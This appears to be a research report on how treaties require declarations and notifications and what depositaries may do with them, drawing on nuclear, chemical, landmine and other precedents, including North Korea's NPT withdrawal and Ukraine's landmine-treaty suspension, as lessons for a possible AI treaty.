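# Treaty Declarations and Notifications: Precedents from Arms Control and Emerging Technology for an AI Treaty

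## Depositaries, declarations and notifications

A treaty declaration is a formal statement of facts or intentions that a state files because a treaty requires or allows it. A state may have to declare how many weapons it owns, which of its factories could make more, or what minimum age it sets for army recruits. Treaties also call for notifications, which mostly report something narrower, such as a state of emergency or a planned missile test. Governments have included these duties in agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, landmines, spacecraft, reactor accidents and, most recently, artificial intelligence. They do so for much the same reason in each case, which is that outsiders can seldom see whether a state is complying, and a written statement gives them something to compare with what they do see.

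Most of these documents go to one of two kinds of office. The depositary is the government or official that keeps a treaty's original text, receives the formal documents that states file under it and tells the parties about them. The implementing body is the organisation or secretariat that runs the treaty day to day, sometimes with its own inspectors. The two are easy to confuse, partly because one official can hold both jobs, but the difference largely determines whether anyone may ask if a declaration is true.

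### What a depositary does

Depositaries began as a way to avoid exchanging ratification documents between every pair of states. Two states can swap documents directly, but fifty would need 1,225 swaps. Governments therefore began to sign a single original and leave it with one state, usually the host of the negotiations, according to the United Nations' *Summary of Practice of the Secretary-General as Depositary of Multilateral Treaties* (1999). International organisations later took over much of the work. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012), the UN Secretary-General is depositary for over 550 multilateral treaties, and the Treaty Section of the UN's legal office does this work on his behalf.

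The British, Soviet (now Russian) and American governments are all depositaries of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003) traces this arrangement to the Cold War, when negotiators wanted every state to join but were unwilling to acknowledge certain governments. The UN Secretary-General refuses to share the role of depositary because two depositaries may follow different practices.

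The general rules are in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which governments adopted in 1969 and which entered into force in 1980. Under Article 76 the negotiating states choose the depositary. They may pick one or more states, an international organisation, or that organisation's chief officer. Article 77 then sets out the duties, which apply unless the treaty or the states concerned provide otherwise. The depositary:

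- keeps the original text and sends out certified copies;
- receives signatures, and receives and keeps all instruments (the formal papers by which a state ratifies or joins), notifications and communications about the treaty;
- examines whether each of these is "in due and proper form", and raises any problem with the state that sent it;
- informs the parties, and the states entitled to become parties, of what has come in, and tells the latter when enough states have ratified for the treaty to take effect;
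- registers the treaty with the UN Secretariat.

The depositary sends this news to governments in a circular called a depositary notification. The name can be confusing because a state's own notification is a different document, which the depositary's circular often just forwards.

Checking form is a much smaller job than it may sound. The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that drafted the Convention, wrote in the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966) that a depositary has no business adjudicating on whether an instrument is valid. Its draft would still have had the depositary examine whether a paper conformed with the treaty. The text that governments adopted three years later has only "due and proper form". Switzerland, which is depositary for a number of treaties, follows the narrow reading. Its foreign ministry, the FDFA, explains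 that it can return an instrument of accession if the wrong person signed it, but that control over substance belongs exclusively to the States Parties, meaning the states that the treaty legally binds. So if a government files a paper denying that it has any weapons, a depositary can look at the signature. It has no mandate to look in the warehouse. (Its options are also few when states quarrel over a filing.)

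Article 102 of the UN Charter requires member states to register every treaty they conclude, and the Secretariat publishes it. Anyone can therefore read about a treaty's duty to make declarations, but whether the declarations themselves are public depends on the treaty.

The depositary must do all of this work impartially. Under Article 76, this duty holds even if the treaty is not in force between some of the parties, or if a state and the depositary disagree about how the depositary does its job. A government that is both depositary and party may argue for its own policy only as a party. The United Nations summary reports that when the parties to a 1976 treaty against hostile environmental modification wanted the Secretary-General to send a letter encouraging more states to join, he felt that a depositary could not make such a call.

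### When a filing counts as made

Under Article 78 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a notification sent through a depositary has two dates. It counts as made when the depositary receives it, and as received by another state only when the depositary has informed that state. If there is no depositary, the sender notifies the other states directly and the two dates coincide.

Under Article 65, a party that wants to end a treaty because, it argues, another party has broken it must notify the other parties, who normally have at least three months after receiving the notice to object. If the notice reaches the depositary on 1 March and the depositary informs another party on 22 March, the first party has given notice as of 1 March, but the other party's three months start on 22 March.

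The International Law Commission was not unanimous on whether a depositary acts as each party's agent, so that a notification received by the depositary counts as received by every party. The majority thought it does not, and considered the depositary merely "a convenient mechanism" for passing papers on. The Commission had heard of cases in which forwarding took weeks. If the depositary were an agent, such delays could use up the time a state had to object, and a state could unknowingly violate rights that another state had claimed in a notification it had not yet seen. The Commission accepted that difficult cases would still arise between the date the depositary received a notification and the date the state received it, and left them to good faith.

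Article 78 covers only the notices that the Vienna Convention itself requires, such as objections to reservations or claims that a treaty is void. The Commission limited it deliberately, because the notices required by other treaties are too varied for a single rule on timing. That seems right, since a missile-launch notice that spent three weeks in the post would arrive well after the launch. Drafters of treaties with urgent notices therefore need to specify routes and deadlines in the text, because they cannot count on Article 78 to supply them.

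### The depositary and the implementing body

The UN Secretary-General is the depositary of both the landmine treaty and the chemical weapons treaty. States send their landmine reports to the Secretary-General, but they send their chemical weapons declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the implementing body in The Hague.

Article III of the chemical weapons treaty requires each state to submit its declaration to "the Organization", the OPCW, within 30 days after the treaty enters into force for that state. The United Nations treaty handbook slightly blurs the depositary's role by citing this declaration as one that a joining state must make and adding that the Secretary-General, as depositary, seeks to ensure that states make such declarations. The Secretary-General can at most remind a state to declare, while the OPCW receives the inventory and has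 inspectors who can count the items on site.

The Secretary-General may not be acting as depositary even when states address a notification to him. UN lawyers separate depositary functions from administrative ones and give them to different staff. For the Law of the Sea Convention, the Treaty Section does the depositary work and the UN's oceans division does the administrative work. Other units handle what states submit under the treaty on registering space objects, and the UN's disarmament office receives the landmine reports. The United Nations guide to final clauses discourages negotiators from giving the depositary new duties that do not fit the role. Negotiators who want someone to question a declaration, rather than just file it, must therefore name another body and give it that power.

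### Kinds of declaration

One way to sort filings is by what makes them due. A joining declaration is due once, when a state signs or joins a treaty or shortly afterwards. For instance, a state that ratifies the 2000 protocol on children in armed conflict must declare the minimum age at which it accepts volunteers into its forces. A periodic declaration is due at fixed intervals, usually every year. Each party to the landmine treaty, for example, must submit an updated report by 30 April covering the previous calendar year. An event notification is due when something has happened or is about to happen. Under Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a state that suspends some of the protected rights in a public emergency must immediately inform the other parties, through the Secretary-General, which provisions it has suspended and why. It must notify them again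 when the suspension ends.

Some treaties require a state to file a declaration even when it has nothing to report. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to declare whether it has any chemical weapons, so a state with none must still file what is called a nil declaration. This is useful because, without it, other parties could not tell whether the state had no weapons or had simply not done the paperwork.

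Filings also differ in legal effect. The United Nations handbook distinguishes four types of statement that a state may attach to its membership of a treaty.

| Statement | Where it comes from | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory declaration | The treaty requires it | Binds the state that makes it | The minimum age for military volunteers |
| Optional declaration | The treaty offers it and the state decides | Binds the state that makes it | Accepting that a UN human rights committee may hear complaints from other states |
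| Interpretative declaration | The state's own initiative, though some treaties provide for it | Explains how the state reads a provision and changes no obligation | A statement on how national law fits the Law of the Sea Convention |
| Reservation | The state's own initiative, within the limits the treaty sets | Excludes or alters a provision for that state | Opting out of compulsory dispute settlement under the UN anti-corruption convention |

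A statement that purports to exclude or modify a treaty provision for the state making it is a reservation, whatever its title. One party to the 2006 convention on disability rights filed a "declaration" that it did not consider itself bound by any provision incompatible with its own rules. Another party objected that this was an impermissible reservation, because nobody could tell how much of the convention the first party had accepted. States may be tempted to do the same with any treaty that requires disclosure, by "interpreting" the duty so narrowly that they have little left to disclose.

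Mandatory declarations include both promises about future conduct, such as a minimum recruitment age, and statements of fact, such as an inventory of nerve gas, which can be false on the day the state files it. The handbook puts both under one heading and correctly says that both bind the state, but this does little to establish whether an inventory's figures are right.

The United Nations guide describes notifications as statements that simply provide information a treaty requires, such as the letters that a country's cars display abroad. A few notifications do change obligations, though. Under the 1951 Refugee Convention, a state that had limited its duties to people fleeing events in Europe could extend them to people fleeing events elsewhere by notifying the Secretary-General.

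### The treaties, and what to ask of them

The main agreements with filing duties that bear on the subject are these:

- The Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) recognises five nuclear-weapon states and obliges all other parties to accept safeguards, the system by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) accounts for and inspects nuclear material.
- The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) bans such weapons outright for its parties and requires each of them to declare whether it has, or used to have, any.
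- The Chemical Weapons Convention (1992) bans chemical weapons, requires parties to declare and destroy their stocks, and extends the duty to declare to parts of the civilian chemical industry.
- The Biological Weapons Convention (1972) bans biological weapons but has no inspectorate, and its parties have agreed to exchange information every year instead.
- The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention (1997), the landmine treaty, bans these mines and requires yearly reports on stocks, mined areas and destruction.
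- A 1988 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union requires at least 24 hours' notice before either side launches a long-range ballistic missile.
- The Hague Code of Conduct (2002), a political commitment and not a treaty, asks a much larger group of states for notice of missile and space launches.
- New START (2010) capped American and Russian strategic nuclear forces and required notice of changes to them; its term ended in February 2026.
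- The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (1986), which states negotiated after Chernobyl, requires a warning when radioactive material may cross a border and endanger another country.
- The space Registration Convention (1974) obliges states to give the UN Secretary-General details of the objects they launch into orbit or beyond.
- The agreement on marine biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction (2023) requires notice of the collection of genetic material from the high seas and the deep seabed.
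- The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (2024) commits parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and requires each to declare how it will deal with private companies.

For each declaration or notification a treaty requires, it is worth asking who receives it, whether it arrives, whether it is true, who can check it, and what happens if it is missing or false.

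The general law of treaties covers only the first few items on that list. For documents that go to a depositary, it identifies the recipient and obliges the depositary to pass them on. Article 77 does not require anyone to pursue a state whose annual report is late. Checking whether a declaration is true means testing both its correctness (whether the stated facts are right) and its completeness (whether the state left anything out). Completeness is usually harder to test because the checker has to look for things that nobody has listed. The power to run either test, and any penalty, must come from the particular treaty.

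## Declarations a state files when it joins a treaty

Ratification is a good time to require a fact or a promise from every party, because each government's lawyers are already preparing papers for the depositary, and the depositary can still send those papers back. Negotiators can make the declaration one of the ratification papers, as in the Council of Europe's AI treaty, so that a state that omits it has not finished joining. Alternatively, they can let the state join first and set a deadline for the declaration. A deadline is easier for governments, but by the time it expires the state is already a party, and the depositary can no longer refuse its ratification papers.

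### Three questions about nuclear weapons

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons sets a deadline. UNODA's *Treaty overview*, a page by the UN's disarmament office, reproduces Article 2 in full. Each party has 30 days, counted from the date the treaty enters into force for it, to send the UN Secretary-General a declaration on three points:

- whether it used to own, possess or control nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices and got rid of its programme before the treaty took effect for it, which includes eliminating or irreversibly converting the facilities;
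- whether it owns, possesses or controls any now;
- whether another state has any on its territory, or in a place under its jurisdiction or control.

The treaty bans both possession and hosting, so a state that answered yes on either of the last two points would normally be admitting a breach. The drafters began both points with "notwithstanding" and a reference to the relevant ban, which lets a nuclear-armed state join first and disarm afterwards.

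A yes also brings further duties. According to Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026* (2026), a state that still has weapons, or hosts another country's, must report its progress in removing them to every meeting of the parties and every review conference until it has finished. A nuclear-armed state that disarms and then joins must agree safeguards with the IAEA that give credible assurance that it has no undeclared nuclear material. It has 180 days to start the talks and 18 months to bring the agreement into force. States that never had such weapons owe no further reports under the treaty's text, though the parties may commit themselves to more in an action plan. The declaration is therefore mainly a way to sort states into groups with different obligations, and yes-or-no answers are enough for that. (The chemical weapons treaty asks for much more, including locations,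 quantities and a plan for destruction.)

Filing a declaration takes little paperwork. The treaty prescribes no form, but the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Model declarations under article 2 of the Treaty* provides templates for four kinds of states: those that never had nuclear weapons, those that once had them, those that host another state's, and those that still have their own. UNODA receives the declarations for the Secretary-General, sends all of them to the parties, and posts online those that states have chosen to make public.

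Nearly every party has filed. As of July 2024, 68 of the 69 states that were parties at the end of 2023 had done so, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to submit declarations*. The exception was Grenada, whose deadline had passed in October 2022. Norwegian People's Aid lists only Indonesia, Sierra Leone and Solomon Islands as filing in 2025. All three filed on time in January, Sierra Leone on the last permitted day. At least 71 of the 74 parties had therefore filed by the end of 2025. Grenada is not on the 2025 list, so either it filed in the second half of 2024 or its declaration was more than three years late by the end of 2025. Ghana, which joined in 2025, is not on the list either, but its declaration may not yet have been due, because the 30-day filing period starts only when the treaty takes effect for a new party, 90 days after it ratifies.

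The number of states that have filed late is less clear. The Monitor records the date of each filing in its online country profiles, but its 2026 report gives no running total. The treaty's first review conference ended in New York on 4 December 2026 with 75 parties, and none of the nine nuclear-armed states attended. WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* covers help for victims of nuclear tests and warnings about nuclear arsenals, but gives no new figures on declarations.

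The filing rate of 96% or more is less impressive because the declarations have been easy to make. No party has or hosts nuclear weapons, so every party could truthfully answer no to both questions about the present, and most only had to fill in a Red Cross template. The record shows that small foreign ministries with nothing to disclose will usually send a short letter when asked. It is weak evidence of what a state that has or hosts nuclear weapons would do, because no such state has joined.

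### A minimum age for recruits

Under Article 3(2) of the protocol on children in armed conflict, each state must deposit a binding declaration "upon ratification of or accession to" the protocol. The declaration must state the minimum age for volunteers and describe the safeguards that keep recruiters from forcing or coercing anyone to enlist. The General Assembly adopted the protocol in May 2000, and it entered into force in February 2002 (United Nations, 2000).

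Negotiators adopted this arrangement because governments disagreed about a single minimum age. Many wanted 18, but the United States and the United Kingdom had long enlisted younger people and would not support a standard that conflicted with their practice. The negotiators settled on a lower minimum for volunteers, still above the age of 15 in the Convention on the Rights of the Child, and left each state to declare its own minimum within that limit. A state's precise commitment therefore depends on its declaration. A state can later strengthen its declaration by notifying the Secretary-General, but the protocol has no procedure for lowering the age.

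The United Nations office for children and armed conflict counts 173 states that have ratified, 7 that have only signed, and 17 that have done neither. If the Secretary-General has applied the rule consistently, all 173 have a declaration on file.

The state promises to keep to the age it declares, but its description of safeguards is a statement of fact, which can already be false when the state files it. For example, a government might claim that its recruiters carefully check birth certificates when they routinely skip this step.

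### When the declaration is missing

The United Nations treaty handbook does not explain how the Secretary-General "seeks to ensure" that a joining state makes a required declaration. The older United Nations summary of depositary practice describes what he has done in similar cases under other treaties.

The convention on the privileges and immunities of the UN's specialised agencies, such as the World Health Organization, requires each joining state to name the agencies to which it will apply the convention. If a state's instrument names none, the Secretary-General tells the state that he will keep the instrument "in abeyance" until the state does so. The 1980 convention on inhumane conventional weapons originally had three protocols and required each state to accept at least two. The Secretary-General has also kept instruments in abeyance under that convention when they did not identify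 two protocols.

Under the general rule in the summary, the Secretary-General does not accept an instrument for deposit if it lacks a necessary element. He asks the government for a proper instrument or a signed correction. The deposit takes place only when that arrives, and he does not inform the other parties until then.

It seems very likely that he would treat a missing recruitment age the same way. This is an inference, since the summary predates the protocol, but the cases match closely. A ratification that gives no minimum age leaves the extent of the state's commitment open, as does one that names no agencies. Because the recruitment declaration is binding, it must also be signed by the head of state, head of government or foreign minister, or by someone one of them has formally authorised.

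An instrument in good order normally counts from the day it reaches UN headquarters, even if the checks take several more days. A defective one counts only from the day the correction arrives, and until then the state has not joined. This gives a government a decent incentive to send the correction promptly if it wants to be a party by a certain date, perhaps for a summit. A government that has lost interest can leave the instrument uncorrected, and the treaty then gains neither the declaration nor the party.

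The Secretary-General is strict about form. He will not accept an instrument signed by a deputy foreign minister unless that person is clearly in charge of the ministry at the time, nor will he accept a letter stating only that the government "intends to accede". But according to the summary, he has no authority to verify whether a state followed its own internal procedure correctly. For a recruitment declaration, he checks only that it gives an age and includes a paragraph on safeguards.

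He could not have used this method on Grenada, because its declaration under the nuclear ban treaty fell due after it had become a party, when there was no ratification left to hold back. Only pressure from other governments remained. The parties have a regular occasion to apply it, since declarations under Article 2 have their own item on the agenda of their meetings, as the draft report of the 2025 session shows (United Nations, 2025). Grenada's long delay suggests that an agenda item is a much weaker tool than refusing to count a ratification.

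### Laws, contact points and jurisdiction

Some treaties require a new party to provide practical information so that other governments know whom to call and what law applies. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (1980) covers the security of such material and crimes involving it. Article 14 requires each party to inform the depositary, who is the head of the IAEA, of the laws and regulations by which it carries out the convention. The depositary periodically passes this information on to the other parties. The duty begins when a state joins, but the article sets no deadline, so it is hard to say when a state that has sent nothing is late.

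The International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism (2005) requires parties to notify the UN Secretary-General of two things. Under Article 7, they name the authorities and liaison points that send and receive information about nuclear terrorism. These contacts must be reachable at all times, and the Secretary-General forwards their names to the other parties and the IAEA. Under Article 9(3), a state must report the jurisdiction it has established over the crimes in the convention when it ratifies.

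The convention obliges each party to be able to prosecute offences committed on its territory or by its nationals. It also allows a party to claim wider jurisdiction, for instance over an attack abroad on one of its citizens. The jurisdiction notice covers these optional claims, and it matters because two or three governments may want to try the same suspect. But a state that has made no optional claim has nothing to notify, and the convention does not require a nil declaration, so a missing notice may mean either that the state made no claim or that it forgot to file.

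This makes filing rates hard to calculate, let alone interpret. Dividing the number of notices under Article 9(3) by the number of parties would count every state that had nothing to notify as a defaulter. Article 14 of the nuclear material convention has the clearer duty, since every party should have some law to report, but it sets no due date, so a count would mix states that had ignored the article with states still drafting their laws. Requiring nil declarations under Article 9(3) and setting a deadline under Article 14 would have fixed most of this.

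The UN is also less formal about notifications. The United Nations handbook says that a notification does not need the signature of one of the three senior office-holders, because it lacks the legal effect of a declaration. The Secretary-General is unlikely to hold up a ratification because a state has not yet named a liaison office. But ratifications have been held up when states did not file the notification choosing their protocols under the inhumane weapons convention. The outcome seems to depend on whether the missing paper determines what the state has agreed to or merely gives other governments useful information.

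### Whether the filing is true, and for how long

Depositaries rely on states' own figures even when those figures have legal consequences. To enter into force, the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer needed at least eleven ratifications, from countries that together accounted for two thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals. The text did not define that estimate. According to the United Nations guide to final clauses, the Secretary-General announced the protocol's entry into force only after information from the parties confirmed that the ratifications exceeded the required figure. The 1996 nuclear test ban avoided this problem by listing in an annex the 44 states that had to ratify, based on IAEA data on who had reactors. Such a list works for facts that negotiators can settle in advance, but not for facts that a state may be hiding.

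Any check on whether a state's declaration under the nuclear ban treaty is true has to come from the IAEA. Article 3 requires each party without nuclear weapons to have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its nuclear material. A party that lacks one has 18 months to bring one into force. Norwegian People's Aid reports that this deadline has applied to Guinea-Bissau, Palestine and Timor-Leste, and all three now have agreements in force. Benin, Cabo Verde and Sao Tome and Principe brought theirs into force after signing the treaty but before ratifying it.

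This is better evidence for tying duties to joining than the Article 2 filings are, because a safeguards agreement demands much more of a government than a short letter does. But the evidence comes from only a handful of states with little or no nuclear industry. Inspectors also rely heavily on the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that gives them more information and wider access, to find what a state has not declared. At the end of 2025, 21 of the 74 parties had no Additional Protocol in force.

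A true declaration can go out of date, and Article 2 does not require states to update it. If Belarus had joined the treaty in 2021, it could truthfully have declared that it hosted no foreign nuclear weapons, yet Norwegian People's Aid lists it among seven states that hosted them in 2025. Hosting them would have broken the treaty's ban, but the 2021 declaration would have stayed on file.

The recruitment protocol deals with this better. Each party must report to the Committee on the Rights of the Child, a UN body of independent experts, within two years and at intervals after that, so the experts can ask whether the safeguards it described still exist. The nuclear terrorism convention instead requires a state to notify the Secretary-General immediately if its jurisdiction changes, a rule that the United Nations guide also quotes from the 1999 convention on terrorist financing. The record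 therefore stays current only if states remember to notify him. He cannot compel a party that forgets, and he may well not know that it has amended its criminal code.

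## What a depositary can do when a filing is disputed

Governments sometimes file papers that are complete and properly signed but that other governments consider legally worthless. A depositary can hold back an incomplete ratification, but it has far less power over these filings. It usually forwards the paper and any objections to the parties and leaves them to argue about what the paper means.

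If a state and the depositary disagree over how the depositary is doing its job, Article 77(2) of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* requires the depositary to bring the question to the signatories and the states that have agreed to be bound or, where appropriate, to the responsible organ of an international organisation. For instance, a government might attach a condition to its ratification that the depositary thinks the treaty forbids. If the government insists, the other states take up the question. Article 77(2) does not cover disputes between two parties. If Norway objects to a Ukrainian filing, for example, the depositary's only duty is to pass on the documents.

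The UN Secretary-General once had a more active role. Before 1952 he would not count a state as a party if it ratified with a reservation and an existing party objected. This gave every existing party a veto, which he had to enforce. The practice caused trouble when the Soviet Union and its allies attached reservations to the Genocide Convention. In January 1952, after an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice, the General Assembly asked him, for future treaties, to circulate reservations and objections without ruling on their legal effect, and to let each state draw its own conclusions.

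He kept some power to refuse. According to the United Nations summary of his practice, he would have to turn away an instrument containing reservations that the treaty prohibits. A governing body can also give a depositary orders. *The Depositary of International Treaties* (1967) reports that in June 1966 the council of the International Telecommunication Union told its Secretary-General not to accept ratifications from the "existing illegal regime in Rhodesia". The same article describes a 1960 case in which the International Court relied on a depositary's reading of a clause on entry into force, partly because no state had challenged it. A depositary's view can therefore be influential when nobody objects, even though the depositary cannot impose it.

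### Three capitals for one treaty

The 1963 test ban prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Its drafters opened it to all states but could not agree on what counted as a state. The United States and Britain did not recognise East Germany, and the Soviet Union did not recognise the Republic of China government on Taiwan. A single depositary would have had to accept or refuse an East German signature, and would have taken a side in the Cold War either way. The UN Secretary-General, U Thant, did not want to decide which governments qualified either. He told the General Assembly later in 1963 that he could apply an "all states" rule only if the Assembly gave him a list of states.

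The drafters therefore made the American, British and Soviet governments joint depositaries, and a state could join through any of the three. East Germany signed in Moscow and the Republic of China signed in Washington. No depositary had to receive an envoy from a government it did not recognise, and President Kennedy could assure the Senate that East Germany's signature did not amount to American recognition. Governments used the same system for the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention.

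Using three depositaries brought rivals under the same rules, but it also produced three registers that did not match. The United States would not accept the Soviet Union's notice that East Germany had signed, so the list of signatories differed between capitals. The United States also regarded the separate ratifications by Soviet Ukraine and Byelorussia as already covered by the Soviet Union's own. A state that filed in all three capitals on different days could have three joining dates, although governments usually count from the first.

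The Republic of China ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in Washington in 1970. When the People's Republic joined in 1992, it declared the 1970 ratification illegal and void. The United States still regards the authorities on Taiwan as bound by the treaty's obligations.

These disagreements did fairly little harm because the disputed governments wanted to be bound. East Germany had promised not to test whether or not the United States listed it as a party. Uncertain status is a much bigger problem when a government wants to leave the treaty.

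### North Korea's two notices

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985 by depositing its papers in Moscow. On 12 March 1993 it announced that it was withdrawing. It complained of joint American and South Korean military exercises and of the IAEA's demand to inspect two sites. The IAEA had made that demand after its inspectors began to doubt North Korea's plutonium declaration.

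Article X of the treaty lets a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must give all other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice describing the events. The article gives the depositaries no part in this and does not name anyone to judge whether the events are extraordinary enough.

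In a joint statement on 1 April 1993, the three depositary governments still questioned whether North Korea's reasons for withdrawing met the test in Article X. In May, the Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider. Neither step cancelled the withdrawal notice, which was due to take effect on 12 June. On 11 June, after talks with the United States in New York, North Korea announced that it had "suspended" its withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary.

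On 10 January 2003, North Korea ended the suspension of its 1993 notice of withdrawal from the NPT and claimed that the withdrawal would take effect the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of the three-month notice period in 1993. This argument is weak because Article X has no procedure for pausing a notice, and other governments can hardly use the three months for diplomacy if a state can return ten years later and leave on one day's notice. On the stricter view, North Korea had to give notice again and could not have left before 10 April 2003.

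That date has long passed, so the one-day argument alone cannot explain why North Korea's status remained open. The more lasting objections are that North Korea's reasons did not satisfy Article X, and that a state should not escape its obligations by leaving after inspectors have found it in breach. But under Article X, the withdrawing party "decides" whether its supreme interests are in danger, which leaves other governments little room to overrule it.

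The parties never decided whether North Korea's withdrawal had taken effect. When they met in Geneva in April 2003, the Hungarian chair, László Molnár, avoided a debate by keeping North Korea's nameplate himself. Later chairs also left the question open. In 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test, the Security Council demanded that it retract its "announcement of withdrawal", a phrase that did not settle the question either. Published counts of the treaty's parties still vary between 190 and 191.

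Leaving North Korea's status unclear suited most governments. If they had declared that it had left the treaty, they would have accepted that a state could build up a nuclear programme as a member and then leave with it. If they had declared that it was still a party, they would have had to say what they would do about a party that openly tested nuclear weapons. The review conferences also work by consensus, so a few governments could have blocked either declaration. The three depositaries could have announced a joint view, but it would not have bound any government.

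### Ukraine's suspension of the landmine treaty

Under Article 20 of the landmine treaty, a withdrawing state must notify the single depositary, the other parties and the Security Council, and must fully explain its reasons. The withdrawal takes effect after six months. If the state is engaged in an armed conflict at that point, it remains bound until the conflict ends.

In the summer of 2025, five states that fear a Russian attack used this article. The United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, the depositary's status list for the treaty, lists their notices and the dates they left.

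| State | Notice filed | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

These were the largest group of withdrawals from any humanitarian disarmament treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. Many governments criticised them, but they caused the depositary no legal difficulty. His circular on Finland, the United Nations' *Finland* (2025), reproduces the government's reasons, gives the date on which the withdrawal "would take effect", and quotes the condition about armed conflict, but does not state whether Finland meets it. None of the five withdrawing states was in fact at war.

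Ukraine was at war, so a withdrawal would not have freed it to use mines until the war ended. It tried suspension instead, which the Ottawa Convention does not mention. Parliament passed the necessary law on 15 July 2025, and Ukraine notified the Secretary-General on 18 July, according to the Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine’s Suspension of the Ottawa Convention*. He circulated the notice three days later. The circular, the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025), has the neutral heading "communication" and contains little beyond one sentence from Ukraine, which states that the government has decided to suspend the treaty as of 17 July, in accordance with the Vienna Convention. The Secretary-General added no effective date and did not comment on whether the suspension was valid.

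Ukraine gave its reasons in a draft law that accompanied the decision. It based its case on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which in narrow cases allows a state to suspend a treaty after a "fundamental change of circumstances". Ukraine argued that it had joined the landmine treaty relying on the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it, and that the Russian invasion had removed an essential basis of its consent.

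Human Rights Watch's *Challenging Ukraine’s Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) gives the case against this. The treaty bans mines "under any circumstances", prohibits reservations, and does not let a withdrawal take effect during a war. Ukraine may not have foreseen this invasion, but it knew that it was joining a treaty made for armed conflicts. Human Rights Watch also argues that Article 62 of the Vienna Convention does not apply in wartime, because Article 73 leaves aside questions arising from the outbreak of hostilities between states. That argument could undercut the organisation's own advice that governments use the Convention's procedure for objecting to the suspension, since the procedure may not apply in wartime either.

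In the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026), Robert Kolb, a law professor in Geneva, is more open to Ukraine's argument. He thinks the war could be seen as a fundamental change, though he notes that no international tribunal has found one since the Vienna Convention took effect. He also considers the simpler argument that a state free to withdraw must be free to take the milder step of suspending. But a suspension justified this way would be subject to the same condition as a withdrawal, so it could take effect only after the war. Kolb concludes that Ukraine remains bound for now, but has some doubt about Article 62.

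He is puzzled that the depositary did not address Ukraine's argument from Article 62 of the Vienna Convention. Most likely, Ukraine never sent it. The notice the Secretary-General circulated does not mention Article 62, even though Article 65 requires a state to include its reasons when it gives notice of a suspension. A bolder depositary could have treated the missing reasons as a defect of form and asked Ukraine to supply them.

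The UN instead left the matter to the parties. Responsible Statecraft's *What use is a mine ban treaty if signers at war change their minds?* quotes a 29 July 2025 letter in which the UN's disarmament chief wrote that any dispute over the decision "is to be settled among the Parties". The article criticises the UN for placing this burden on them.

Under Article 65, a single objection prevents a state from simply going ahead. If the other parties received Ukraine's notice when the Secretary-General circulated it on 21 July, they had until 21 October to object. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025), from the parties' meeting that December, lists objections sent to the Secretary-General by Belgium, Austria and Switzerland on 17 October, Norway on 20 October and Colombia on 4 December. Ireland objected to Ukraine directly. France, New Zealand, Australia and Britain sent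 communications or made statements. That makes ten of the 166 parties at the time. Many of the rest probably disliked the suspension too but did not want to complain about Ukraine in writing while Russia was attacking it.

At the December meeting, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL 2025) pressed for an explicit ruling. It recalled that negotiators had rejected a similar wartime exception in 1997, and warned that saying the treaty did "not provide for" suspension would settle nothing. The parties largely agreed. On 5 December they affirmed that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation", and called on Ukraine "as a State Party" to keep engaging with them. The final report does not list Ukraine among the participating states.

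Ukraine did not change course. According to LB.ua's *МЗС пояснило відмову від зобовязань України за Оттавською конвенцією* (2026), its foreign ministry defended the decision in April 2026 as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter and pointed to similar steps by Poland, Finland and the Baltic states. But those states had withdrawn under the treaty's own withdrawal clause, and self-defence is not one of the Vienna Convention's grounds for suspension.

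By late November 2026 the treaty had 162 parties, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). This total includes Ukraine, since Lebanon had joined and only the other five had left. The organisation reports that Ukraine has acquired, produced and used new anti-personnel mines, including drone-delivered types. The parties have answered the legal question, but Ukraine still maintains that it has suspended the treaty, according to an AFP report in Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel*.

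### Should a depositary be able to refuse?

Ukraine's notice is a fairly good argument for a stronger depositary. Nearly five months passed between the notice and the parties' reply, and for much of that time the official record contained Ukraine's claim and no objection. Refusing the notice would also have been less of a departure from existing practice than it sounds. The Secretary-General already has to refuse instruments that contain prohibited reservations, and the ICBL argues that a wartime suspension could amount to one. But that practice concerns the documents states use to join a treaty, so he would have had to extend it to a notice from an existing party.

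A refusal would also have put the burden of contesting the filing on an official with no stake in the war, instead of on Ukraine's allies. There were few written objections, which suggests that allies are bad at enforcing a treaty against each other.

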